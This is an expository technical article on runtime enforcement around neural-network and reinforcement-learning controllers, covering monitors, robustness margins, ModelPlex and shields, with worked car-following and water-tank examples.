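# Runtime enforcement of specifications around learned controllers

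## Learned controllers and their specifications

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, trained to map observed states to actions. Engineers have trained such components to drive cars, fly drones and advise pilots on avoiding collisions, partly because training can balance aims such as comfort and energy use that are awkward to write into a control law. Because the mapping comes from training and not from hand-written rules, engineers cannot read through it to check that every action it produces is safe. One response is runtime enforcement, in which software around the controller compares each proposed action with a formal specification while the system runs, and replaces the actions that violate it.

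The controller and the physical system form a closed loop. The controller reads the state, for instance the gap to the car ahead and the speed at which that gap is shrinking, and outputs an action. The action changes the state, which the controller reads again at the next step. A decision can therefore cause harm several steps later, and a network that behaves well in one loop may behave badly in another. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool of that name, describes a five-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, trained to keep a safe distance behind another car. The developers trained it using a simplified linear model of how the car moves. The network worked well with that model, but when they verified the same network with a more realistic nonlinear model, every result was "unsafe".

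Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning. A training program, the agent, picks an action, and the environment, typically a simulator, returns a new state and a numerical reward. Over many episodes, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to raise the expected total reward. A designer can make crashes rarer by attaching a large penalty to them, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the penalty does not guarantee safety, either during exploration, when the agent tries actions with unknown consequences, or afterwards, when it uses the best actions it has found. Expected reward is an average, so a dangerous state that the agent seldom reaches in training has little effect on it.

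### The limits of testing

Running the trained controller many times and counting the failures can't show that it always meets its specification. Gap and speed are real numbers, so the loop has infinitely many states, and tests visit only finitely many of them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, repeat an old rule of software engineering that testing can often reveal only the presence of failures, not their absence. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish falsification, a search for one input that breaks the specification, from verification, which aims to prove that all executions satisfy it. Falsification has the same limit as testing, because failing to find such an input doesn't prove that none exists.

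The gap between a learned controller's behavior and its specification can be large. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, trained networks to drive behind another car in a highway simulator. The simulated cars follow a traffic model in which emergency braking is rare, and the first network never learned to handle it. When the front car braked hard, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, even though every run began in a state from which timely braking prevents a collision.

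A second network was trained differently. In each control round, a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop, and 80% of the starting states were ones from which the controller could still avoid a crash. The new network then had no crashes in 1,000 test starts behind a braking car. However, a verification tool that searched the whole range of inputs returned 11,059 regions of states in which the network's action broke the safety condition. Simulations from representative points in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

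In 181 of the ordinary runs and 40 of the braking runs, the car crashed even if it braked at once, because the simulator advances time in coarse steps. With finer steps, braking at once avoided the collision, but the crash caused by the network remained in almost all cases. The number of regions does not measure how often a car would enter one. The thousand test runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for starting states drawn in the same way.

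*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes a similar case with an airship. After 1.4 million training steps, the neural network steered around obstacles in gusty wind for 30,000 test steps without crashing. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions over large parts of the input space. These actions cause harm only under particular sequences of gusts, which the test almost never generated because it drew the wind uniformly at random. More tests of the same kind would probably have increased confidence in the controller without making it safer.

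### Traces and properties

A trace is the sequence of states and actions that a system produces as it runs. One might begin "gap 16 m, closing at 10 m/s; hold speed; gap 11 m, closing at 10 m/s; brake". A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. It can be a set of traces, such as all those in which the gap stays positive, or a relation between states, such as "one step raises the closing speed by at most 1 m/s". A common notation for sets of traces is linear temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris and colleagues use it to specify that an office robot must never be in the conference room while the room is busy, and must eventually visit the break room.

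The two demands on the robot are different kinds of property. "Never in the busy conference room" is a safety property, meaning that any violation can be seen in a finite part of the trace. Once the robot has entered the room, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Some safety properties concern single states, like "two robots never collide". Others extend over time, such as Könighofer and colleagues' example that whenever one signal rises, a second must rise within the next five time steps.

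"Eventually visits the break room" is a liveness property. No finite trace violates it, because the robot may still visit later. In *Safety and Liveness*, Tripakis (2019) formally defines a liveness property as one for which every finite trace σ has an infinite continuation ρ such that σ followed by ρ satisfies the property. Adding a deadline to such a requirement makes it a safety property. For example, "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a finite trace violates it if the drone has not reached its target after 30 minutes.

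Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining liveness*, proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car reaches its exit without touching the car ahead" combines the safety property that the car never touches the one ahead with the liveness property that it eventually reaches its exit. The distinction matters for enforcement because a car that brakes and never moves again can satisfy the safety property forever. Shields and similar enforcers, which block or replace dangerous actions, mostly enforce safety and leave progress to the trained network.

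An enforcer of the specification "the gap is positive" must act before the trace violates it. Suppose that the gap is 9 m, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the brakes can reduce that speed by 5 m/s every second. The trace has not yet violated the specification, but a collision is already certain because braking to a closing speed of zero takes 10 m. The enforcer therefore needs a stricter condition, which also requires the gap to be long enough for braking to prevent a collision.

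Such a condition on states is an invariant, meaning that once true, it stays true under every permitted action. The permitted actions come from a control envelope, a nondeterministic controller that lists, for each state, every action proven safe there. Prebet and colleagues illustrate both with a deliberately simple model of a car. The car is at position x, can set its velocity w to any value at least once every T seconds, and must keep x above zero. The envelope permits every w for which x + Tw > 0, and the invariant is x > 0.

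In *CESAR*, a method for computing envelopes automatically (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), an action is permissible if running it for one control cycle keeps the invariant true. The method also requires the envelope to permit at least one action in every state that satisfies the invariant, since otherwise the controller could follow the rules into a state where it has no legal move. Envelopes are useful because a single proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, including those too complicated to analyse directly.

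### A car closing on the car ahead

In a less crude example, adapted from Teuber and colleagues, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap between them is p metres, and the closing speed is v metres per second, positive when the gap is shrinking. The controller sets the following car's acceleration a, between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s², and chooses a new value every T = 0.5 s. Because the front car's speed is constant, the closing speed changes at rate a. The safety property is that p stays above zero.

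Suppose the controller picks a and the car holds it for the whole cycle. The gap shrinks by vT + aT²/2, and the closing speed becomes v + aT. From then on the controller may have no better option than full braking. Shedding a closing speed u at 5 m/s² uses up u²/(2·5) metres. The gap has to accommodate both distances, so the envelope permits a if

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2·5) < p.

The rule is valid as long as v + aT is not negative. The gap then never widens during the cycle, so it is smallest at the end, and checking it there will catch any contact between the cars earlier in the cycle.

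Full braking deserves a separate look, because everything else depends on it. With a = −5 and T = 0.5 the left-hand side becomes

0.5v − 0.625 + (v − 2.5)²/10 = v²/10,

since the other terms cancel. Braking is therefore permitted exactly when p > v²/(2·5), and this condition is the invariant. If it holds at the start of a cycle, the envelope permits at least one action. If the controller takes any permitted action, the rule ensures that the remaining gap exceeds the braking distance for the new closing speed, which is the same condition again. By induction the car never hits the one ahead, however long the trip.

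In the state p = 16, v = 10, the invariant holds because full braking needs 10 m. The sums for four possible accelerations are as follows.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Closed during the cycle (m) | Closing speed afterwards (m/s) | Braking distance afterwards (m) | Total (m) | Permitted at p = 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 5.25 | 11 | 12.10 | 17.35 | no |
| +0.87 | 5.11 | 10.44 | 10.89 | 16.00 (just under) | yes |
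| 0 | 5.00 | 10 | 10.00 | 15.00 | yes |
| −5 | 4.38 | 7.5 | 5.63 | 10.00 | yes |

Solving 15 + 1.125a + 0.025a² = 16 gives the limit, a ≈ 0.87. A controller that holds its speed for one cycle reaches p = 11, v = 10. It then has to brake almost at once, and if it brakes fully, the closing speed reaches zero with 1 m to spare. The envelope can be this permissive because it only has to exclude collisions, while passenger comfort is left to the reward.

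When v + aT is negative, the closing speed passes through zero during the cycle, and the gap is smallest at that moment. For example, with a gap of 7.8 cm, a closing speed of 0.4 m/s and a = −1, the inequality requires a gap of only 7.6 cm. But the car would need 8 cm to stop closing, so the cars touch. Teuber and colleagues therefore add a condition for this case, which amounts to p > v²/(2|a|). Full braking meets this condition whenever the invariant holds, so the argument above remains valid.

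The numbers in the example are convenient for hand calculation. Teuber and colleagues used a cycle of 0.1 s and a limit of 100 on both acceleration and braking, and compared trained networks with the resulting envelope. In one network, with four layers of 64 neurons, about 3% of the inputs led to unsafe actions. One wrong decision, at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, ended in a crash, although full braking would have needed a distance of only about 3.1. Kabra and colleagues obtain the same inequality for a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track section, with the remaining distance in place of the gap.

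The proof depends on the front car keeping its speed. If the follower drives at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, the closing speed is again 10 m/s. If both then brake at 5 m/s² until they stop, the follower travels 90 m and the front car 40 m, so a safe gap would have to exceed 50 m, and 16 m is far too short. Prebet and colleagues drop the assumption. Their envelope allows for the front car braking as hard as it can at any time, and compares the points at which the two cars would stop. This requires a longer following distance. Any guarantee of this sort holds only if the surroundings behave as the proof's model assumes.

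Even with a correct model, the envelope does not change the network, so a trained controller may still propose +2 at p = 16 and v = 10. Software around the network can catch the proposal and substitute a permitted value. Alternatively, the program itself can include the inequality as a statement, which a solver executes by finding a value of a that satisfies it. A program that mixes such statements with ordinary ones is a mixed program. How does enforcement around the network differ from executing the specification inside the program? And can a trained component be a refinement of a specification, meaning that it keeps every guarantee the specification gives and can therefore replace it, if nobody derived the component from that specification?

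## Monitors that turn a specification into a verdict

Before software can replace an unsafe action, it has to recognise one. The simplest program for this is a monitor, which reads a trace as it grows and reports whether the trace satisfies the specification, violates it or is still inconclusive. A monitor works as well for a trained network as for hand-written code because it doesn't look inside the controller. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, presents monitoring as a complement to checking a model in advance, because a monitor examines only the execution taking place.

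The specification often begins as an English sentence. FRET, a NASA tool, translates restricted English such as "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0" into temporal logic. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 requirements written in this form for a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. The team built runtime monitors from the resulting formulas and used them in simulation and on a physical test bed.

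### From a formula to an automaton

Linear temporal logic describes infinite traces, but a monitor observes only a finite part of one, so it usually gives one of three verdicts. It outputs "true" if every continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, "false" if no continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. A finite trace with the verdict "true" is called a good prefix, and one with the verdict "false" is called a bad prefix.

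To build the monitor, a program translates both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. In each automaton, the program marks the states from which at least one continuation leads to acceptance. If no run of the formula's automaton on a finite trace ends in a marked state, then no continuation satisfies the formula, and the verdict is "false". If the same happens in the negation's automaton, no continuation violates the formula, and the verdict is "true".

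One finite trace can lead a Büchi automaton to several states, so the program builds a deterministic machine that tracks the whole set. Running the two deterministic machines side by side gives the monitor, a finite automaton with a verdict attached to each state. The construction can require a lot of computation. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a two-step translation from formula to Büchi automaton whose second step can enlarge the automaton exponentially, and tracking sets of states can cause a second exponential increase. All of this happens before the system starts, and while the system runs, the monitor only looks up one transition per step.

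Take the specification "once opened, the valve stays open for three steps", counting the step at which it opens. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", the formula is

G((¬open ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

If the valve starts closed, the monitor needs five states: closed, open for one step, open for two steps, open for three or more steps, and violation. The monitor enters the violation state when the valve closes after being open for only one or two steps.

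| Step | Valve | Monitor state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | closed | undecided |
| 2 | open | open for one step | undecided |
| 3 | open | open for two steps | undecided |
| 4 | open | open for three or more | undecided |
| 5 | closed | closed | undecided |
| 6 | open | open for one step | undecided |
| 7 | closed | violation | false |

The verdict "false" is permanent, whatever the valve does from step 8 on. This monitor can never output "true", because a valve that has behaved well so far might still close too early next time. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) includes a small formula that can receive either verdict. The formula holds if a signal never occurs or if it occurs at the second step. The verdict is "true" if the signal occurs at the second step, and "false" if it occurs at the first step but not the second. If it occurs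 at neither, the monitor stays undecided until the signal appears, and then outputs "false".

A monitor built this way gives its verdict as early as the formula allows. Suppose the valve must also be closed at step 4. If it opens at step 3, the two requirements already conflict, and the monitor outputs "false" one step before the trace shows a fault.

### Properties that no monitor can decide

Some formulas never receive a verdict. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. A monitor cannot decide this from any finite trace, because a drone that has made many visits may stop making them, and one that has stayed away for a long time may return.

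Bollig's lecture notes define a formula as monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to a verdict. The table applies this definition to six formulas, where F means "eventually".

| Formula | Meaning | Verdicts a monitor can reach | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p always holds | false | yes |
| F p | p holds at some point | true | yes |
| X p | p holds at the second step | true or false | yes |
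| GF p | p holds infinitely often | none | no |
| FG p | from some point on, p always holds | none | no |
| X p ∨ GF p | p holds at the second step or infinitely often | true, at the second step only | no |

With the last formula, a monitor may output "true" at the second step, but if p fails there, no later observation can produce a verdict. Bollig calls a finite trace from which no verdict is reachable an ugly prefix. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. All safety properties are monitorable, although a monitor for one may remain undecided forever if the system behaves correctly.

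A requirement's wording can decide which row it falls into. In FRET, a requirement with no stated timing becomes an "eventually" formula, and Farrell and colleagues found "eventually" among the most common timings in their four case studies. A monitor can confirm a plain "eventually" but never report its violation. For "whenever a sensor fails, the controller eventually recovers", it can do neither, because each failure might still be followed by a recovery and each recovery by another failure. Engineers who want a monitor to catch slow recoveries have to add a deadline.

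Limited sensors cause a different kind of uncertainty. In one of Bollig's examples, an error is invisible, but a visible signal always follows it after a finite delay. The monitor therefore detects the error eventually, but the delay has no fixed bound. In another, traces with and without the error look identical, so the monitor can never determine whether it occurred. A network that interprets camera images may not even have a formula to monitor, since nobody has written down exactly which images contain a pedestrian.

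### A margin instead of a verdict

For continuous quantities such as distance, a yes-or-no verdict does not show how close the system came to a violation. Signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic for real-valued signals, can also assign a formula a signed number called its robustness. The robustness of "gap > 0" at a given moment is the gap itself. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over a time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum. The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

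The car in the running example is 16 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s. It holds its speed for one half-second cycle and then brakes fully, at 5 m/s².

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap minus braking distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 10.0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 11.00 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 6.63 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.50 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1.63 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1 |

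The smallest gap is 1 m, so the robustness of "the gap stays positive for 2.5 s" is +1. If the specification required a gap of more than 2 m throughout, the robustness would be −1. A car that braked fully from the start would have a smallest gap of 6 m and score +6 on the first specification, although the verdict for both cars is "true". Robustness also gives the measurement error below which the verdict still holds. Here, the real gap stays positive if every measured gap is wrong by less than 1 m.

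The robustness of "always" can never rise during the drive, because it is the minimum over all moments so far. After half a second, the smallest gap so far is 11 m, which looks safe, but the car must now brake almost immediately. The last column, the margin of the invariant p > v²/(2·5), gives a better warning. It drops to 1 m as soon as the car can no longer delay braking. Full braking then reduces the gap and the braking distance by equal amounts, so the margin stays at 1 m.

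When a formula combines different quantities, their margins need a common scale before they can be compared. Taking the smaller of 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second only makes sense after someone has chosen that scale, and the choice affects which part of the specification determines the result.

### Deriving a monitor from a safety proof

A monitor can use a model of the physical system to rule out impossible continuations. Given the car's braking limit, it could output "false" before the cars touch, as soon as the gap is too short for full braking to prevent a collision. That verdict comes too late to act on, because the monitor outputs only "undecided" while the collision can still be avoided.

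Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that checking the invariant on the current state has the same weakness. At p = 16 and v = 10, the car satisfies the invariant, but accelerating at +2 m/s² for one cycle breaks it. A monitor that reacts only when the invariant fails detects the mistake half a second too late.

ModelPlex instead checks transitions, which are pairs of an old and a new state. It starts from a hybrid program, a model that combines the steps of a controller with differential equations for the physical system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains the notation. If α is one control decision followed by one stretch of physical motion, then α* repeats this any number of times. The formula φ → [α*]ψ means that every run of the loop from a state satisfying φ ends in a state satisfying ψ. For the car, ψ is "the gap is positive".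 The theorem prover KeYmaera X helps engineers prove such formulas in differential dynamic logic.

The safety proof covers every run of the model. A monitor must therefore check whether at least one run leads from the real system's old state to its new one. In the logic, this condition is ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺), where ⟨α*⟩ means "after some run of the model" and x⁺ stands for the observed new values. Evaluating it directly would involve loops, free choices and differential equations, so ModelPlex uses the prover in advance to derive an arithmetic formula that implies it.

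Mitsch and Platzer demonstrate the derivation on a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses a flow f, positive for filling and negative for draining. The model limits draining to 1 litre per second and requires f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. The derivation replaces the loop by a single pass and turns the free choice of flow into "there is an f such that". It then solves the differential equation, which gives a level of x + ft after t seconds. Finally, it fills in the observed flow f⁺ and time t⁺, which removes the remaining "there is". The result is

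−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive observations passes such a check, then every observed state is safe. The arithmetic formula may reject some transitions that the original formula accepts, but never the reverse.

#### Controller monitor and model monitor

The conditions on the tank fall into two groups. The controller monitor checks the chosen action before it reaches the actuators. For the tank, it checks the bounds on f⁺. For the car, it checks that the proposed acceleration lies inside the control envelope, so at p = 16 and v = 10 it rejects +2 and accepts holding speed. Before deployment, a verification tool may also be able to prove that the network satisfies the controller monitor's formula for every relevant input.

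The model monitor checks whether the physical system still behaves as modelled by comparing the old state with the next measured one. If the car holds its speed for half a second, the model predicts a gap of 11 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s. If the front car brakes at 5 m/s² during that time, contrary to the model, the measured gap is 10.4 m and the closing speed is 12.5 m/s. The controller monitor correctly accepted the action under the model's assumptions, but only the model monitor detects that those assumptions have failed.

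In this case, the detection comes too late, because braking from 12.5 m/s takes 15.6 m. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which assumes a bound on how far reality can deviate from the model. It checks whether the invariant would hold until the next decision in the worst case. Without such a bound, no monitor could guarantee safety. If the front car may brake at up to 1 m/s², holding speed at p = 16 requires 16.15 m in the worst case, so the monitor rejects it. The fallback needs a similar allowance, because the front car may keep braking after the follower starts to brake.

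In a simulation of the water tank, the monitors caught different faults. The controller ran every two seconds. At 4 s, it chose an excessive inflow, and the controller monitor replaced this with a command to drain the tank. Between 12 and 14 s, an unmodelled disturbance added to the flow. The controller monitor could not detect this, but the model monitor detected it at 14 s, early enough for the fallback to keep the level safe. The model monitor alone would have let the excessive inflow continue for a full cycle before detecting it.

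Sensors and actuators are never exact, so a model monitor that requires a gap of precisely 11 m would raise constant false alarms. Engineers can make the monitor more tolerant by including expected errors in the model, but the safety proof must then cover those errors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors only partly reveal the state.

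Model monitors can also be much larger than controller monitors. For a cruise-control case study, an early version of the tool produced a controller monitor with 84 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and a model monitor with 1,111. Evaluating either monitor takes time proportional to its size, which is far less than proving a formula during the drive would take. Rounding errors could turn a narrow failure into a pass, so Mitsch and Platzer calculate with intervals guaranteed to contain the true values.

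The monitor is also software and may contain bugs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this in *VeriPhy* by using three theorem provers to generate verified executables from verified models. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. The only remaining assumption about the physical world is that the model is accurate, which the monitors check at runtime.

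When a model monitor's check fails, the system still has to determine what the learned controller should do next. ModelPlex switches to a fallback action. Könighofer and colleagues describe a different approach by Fulton and Platzer, Justified Speculative Control, which restricts a learning agent to proved actions only while the environment matches the model. Once it doesn't, the agent may also try actions without a proof. This is reasonable if the old proof is no longer useful in the new situation, but the agent then acts without a safety guarantee.

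### From checking to enforcing

The theory of enforcement began in computer security, where the monitored system is usually a program that can be stopped. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes security automata, which read each action of a program before it takes effect and terminate the program if they have no transition for that action. For the valve, a security automaton would allow the command to open and then stop the program if it tried to close the valve one step later. Schneider showed that mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, because stopping a program cannot make a required event happen.

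The edit automaton, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker describe in *Edit Automata* (2005), can also suppress an action or insert one that the program did not request. Suppose a shop's software must never ship an item without charging for it. The automaton can suppress "ship", wait for "charge", and then insert "ship" before letting the charge through, so that the two always occur together. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require the output to satisfy the property and the automaton to preserve the meaning of any sequence that was already acceptable. By holding actions back until the sequence becomes acceptable, edit automata can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

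Neither method carries over directly to a control loop. Terminating the car's controller does not stop the car, which keeps closing at 10 m/s and makes contact after 1.6 s unless something else brakes. If the enforcer instead withholds the network's proposals for two cycles while the car holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 6 m, less than the 10 m needed to brake. As Könighofer and colleagues note, an enforcer cannot halt the environment and must decide immediately whether to execute or replace an action.

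Suppose a valve must stay open for three ticks, but the controller commands "open, closed". An edit automaton could insert two "open" commands before "closed", producing four commands from two. In a control loop, each command belongs to one tick, so the enforcer must instead replace "closed" with "open" at the second and third ticks, and can let the valve close at the fourth. The enforcer also controls only part of the trace. When one car follows another, for example, it can change the follower's acceleration but cannot suppress the front car's braking.

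Könighofer and colleagues add that traditional enforcers intervene only when the trace is about to violate the specification. A security automaton for "the gap is positive" would intervene only when the next step would bring the cars into contact, too late for braking to help.

An enforcer for a control loop therefore has to produce exactly one action per tick and check that each action leaves a safe continuation. It can pass any proposed action that the controller monitor accepts and replace any other with a permitted one. For the car, full braking is always a permitted replacement while the invariant holds. In systems without such an obvious escape, the enforcer has to use a model of the environment to look ahead and avoid states from which every action eventually leads to a violation.

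## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A shield does most of its looking ahead before the system starts. Engineers supply a specification and a model of the environment, and a program computes every state from which the environment could force a violation. The program stores the actions that keep the system out of those states, so at run time the shield only looks up the stored actions for the current state. Shields originated as enforcers for reactive systems, programs that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that are still learning.

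One example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how energy use depends on the water level, but the limits on the flows are known. Water leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second, and it enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open.

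### From the specification to a game

The synthesis program first translates the specification into a safety automaton, which tracks the trace like the valve monitor described earlier. The rule now covers closing as well as opening, so the automaton has three states for an open valve, three for a closed one, and one for violations.

Engineers also write a finite abstraction of the environment. It must be conservative, meaning it includes every behaviour the real environment can show, and possibly others. For the tank, the abstraction allows the level to rise by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and to fall by 0 to 1 litre per second while it is closed. It leaves out the heater because energy use doesn't affect safety.

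Running the two automata side by side gives a game between the controller and the environment. Each second, the controller picks a valve setting, and the environment picks any change in level that the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the specification holds forever. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, a winning strategy works for every possible sequence of flows, including unlikely ones.

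In a real tank, the level might do something that the abstraction rules out, such as jumping by five litres. The controller then wins the game, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting state a paradise state. Engineers can treat reaching it as an alarm, much like a failed model monitor, but the shield allows every action from then on.

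### Tracing the fixpoint in a small tank

A smaller tank, for example, holds 10 litres, with levels in whole litres, and the controller makes one decision per second. Levels 1 to 9 are safe. Combined with the six valve states, they give 54 game states. Until the valve has kept its setting for three seconds, the controller's only legal action is to leave it alone.

The program finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, by marking all other states as dangerous. It starts with the states that violate the specification, here level 0 and levels of 10 or more. In each round, it marks every state in which every legal action could lead to a state that is already marked. It stops when a round marks no new states, which means it has reached a fixpoint.

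| Valve setting so far | Levels marked in round 1 | Levels marked in round 2 | Levels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed for 1 s | 1 | 2 | 3–9 |
| closed for 2 s | 1 | none | 2–9 |
| closed for 3 s or more | none | none | 1–9 |
| open for 1 s | 8, 9 | 6, 7 | 1–5 |
| open for 2 s | 8, 9 | none | 1–7 |
| open for 3 s or more | none | none | 1–9 |

Round 1 marks the states at level 1 in which the valve closed one or two seconds ago, because the valve has to stay closed and the tank may run dry within a second. It also marks the states at level 8 in which the valve opened one or two seconds ago, because the valve has to stay open and the tank may overflow. Round 2 marks states that can lead to these. A tank at level 2 whose valve closed one second ago may drop to level 1, with the valve closed for two seconds, and a tank at level 6 may rise to level 8 while the valve still has to stay open. Round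 3 marks no new states, so 45 of the 54 states remain.

The winning region includes every state in which the controller may switch the valve, but some actions available in those states can lead outside it. The shield removes those actions.

| Level (litres) | Allowed if closed for 3 s or more | Allowed if open for 3 s or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | keep open |
| 2–3 | open or keep closed | keep open |
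| 4–7 | keep closed | keep open or close |
| 8–9 | keep closed | close |

Opening the valve at level 4 commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank. Closing it at level 3 commits the controller to three seconds of outflow, which could empty the tank.

The full-size tank works the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a game with 602 states and synthesised the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since 93 + 6 = 99, and keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. In general, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the fixpoint computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The graph can be very large, because the number of states in the specification is multiplied by the number in the abstraction.

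### Placing the shield before or after the learner

A shield placed before the learner, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of only the safe actions at each step, and the agent picks one. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions, which versions of some common algorithms, such as deep Q-learning, can do.

A post-posed shield sits after the learner and checks each action the agent chooses. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. The shield requires no change to the agent, so engineers can add it to a network that is already trained. The agent can also submit several ranked actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If all of them are unsafe, the shield picks a different action that is safe. The agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield must stay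 in place.

Both kinds of shield are meant to restrict the agent as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues call this minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if the environment could force a violation after it. To prove that their shields have this property, they suppose that the shield blocked some action and construct a second environment that also fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which every outcome the abstraction allows has a positive probability. If the shield had allowed the action in this environment, a violation would have been possible whatever the agent did next.

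Minimum interference is therefore relative to the abstraction, and a coarse abstraction can make a shield block actions that are actually safe. Suppose the car in the running example is again 16 m behind the other and closing at 10 m/s, and can either brake fully or hold its speed. The exact calculation allows it to hold its speed for one more half-second cycle, with 1 m to spare.

Now suppose the shield's model stores the gap in cells one metre wide, so that the environment player can assume the smallest gap in each cell. One cycle at constant speed reduces the gap from 16 m to 11 m. Braking then reduces it to 6.63 m, which counts as 6 m. Two more cycles of braking bring it to 2.88 m, which counts as 2 m, and then to 0.13 m, which counts as zero while the car is still closing at 2.5 m/s. A collision is therefore possible in this model, so the shield forbids the car to hold its speed when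 the gap is 16 m.

With cells of 12.5 cm, the braking distances fit the grid exactly, and the shield allows the action. For gaps of up to 100 m and 13 possible closing speeds, this grid has 10,400 states, compared with 1,300 for a grid with 1 m cells.

### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulated worlds, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Environment | What the shield had to prevent | Synthesis time | Outcome with the shield |
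|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with four bombs | hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | no negative rewards, faster learning |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | hitting walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | no negative rewards |
| car driving around a block | hitting a wall | 2 s | no crashes, faster learning |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | running out of oxygen, surfacing too early without divers | not given | no violations, similar scores |
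| water tank | overflowing, running dry, switching too soon | under 1 s | optimal policy found sooner |

In the grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On the larger grid, only one variant found the best path. Its agent ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

In one experiment, a car moved 3 pixels per step through a scene of 480 by 480 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A neural network with three hidden layers chose among eight headings. The only information the shield needed was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. Without the shield, the car was still crashing when the experiment ended.

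These results are early evidence that a small model can be enough to protect an agent whose task is much more complicated. They provide little evidence about the effects of errors in the model or in perception, because the grid-world abstractions were exact and the Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent received only images.

### Shields for models with probabilities

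A worst-case shield is useless if every action could end badly. For instance, a sensor that fails once in a million readings might make every action of a drone unsafe in the worst case. Engineers can instead model the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The shield allows an action if its risk stays below a chosen threshold.

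The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the agent takes this action now and the safest available actions afterwards. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and r(s′, h−1) is the lowest achievable risk from s′ over the remaining steps, then

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′, h−1), summed over all next states s′.

The program computes r for zero steps, then for one step, and so on up to h. Its running time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. Engineers usually choose a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission, because even a tiny risk that recurs forever eventually leads to a violation.

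*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of the threshold with a simulated delivery drone. At each step, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, keeping slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. With a threshold of zero, it flew around the building and earned a lower reward.

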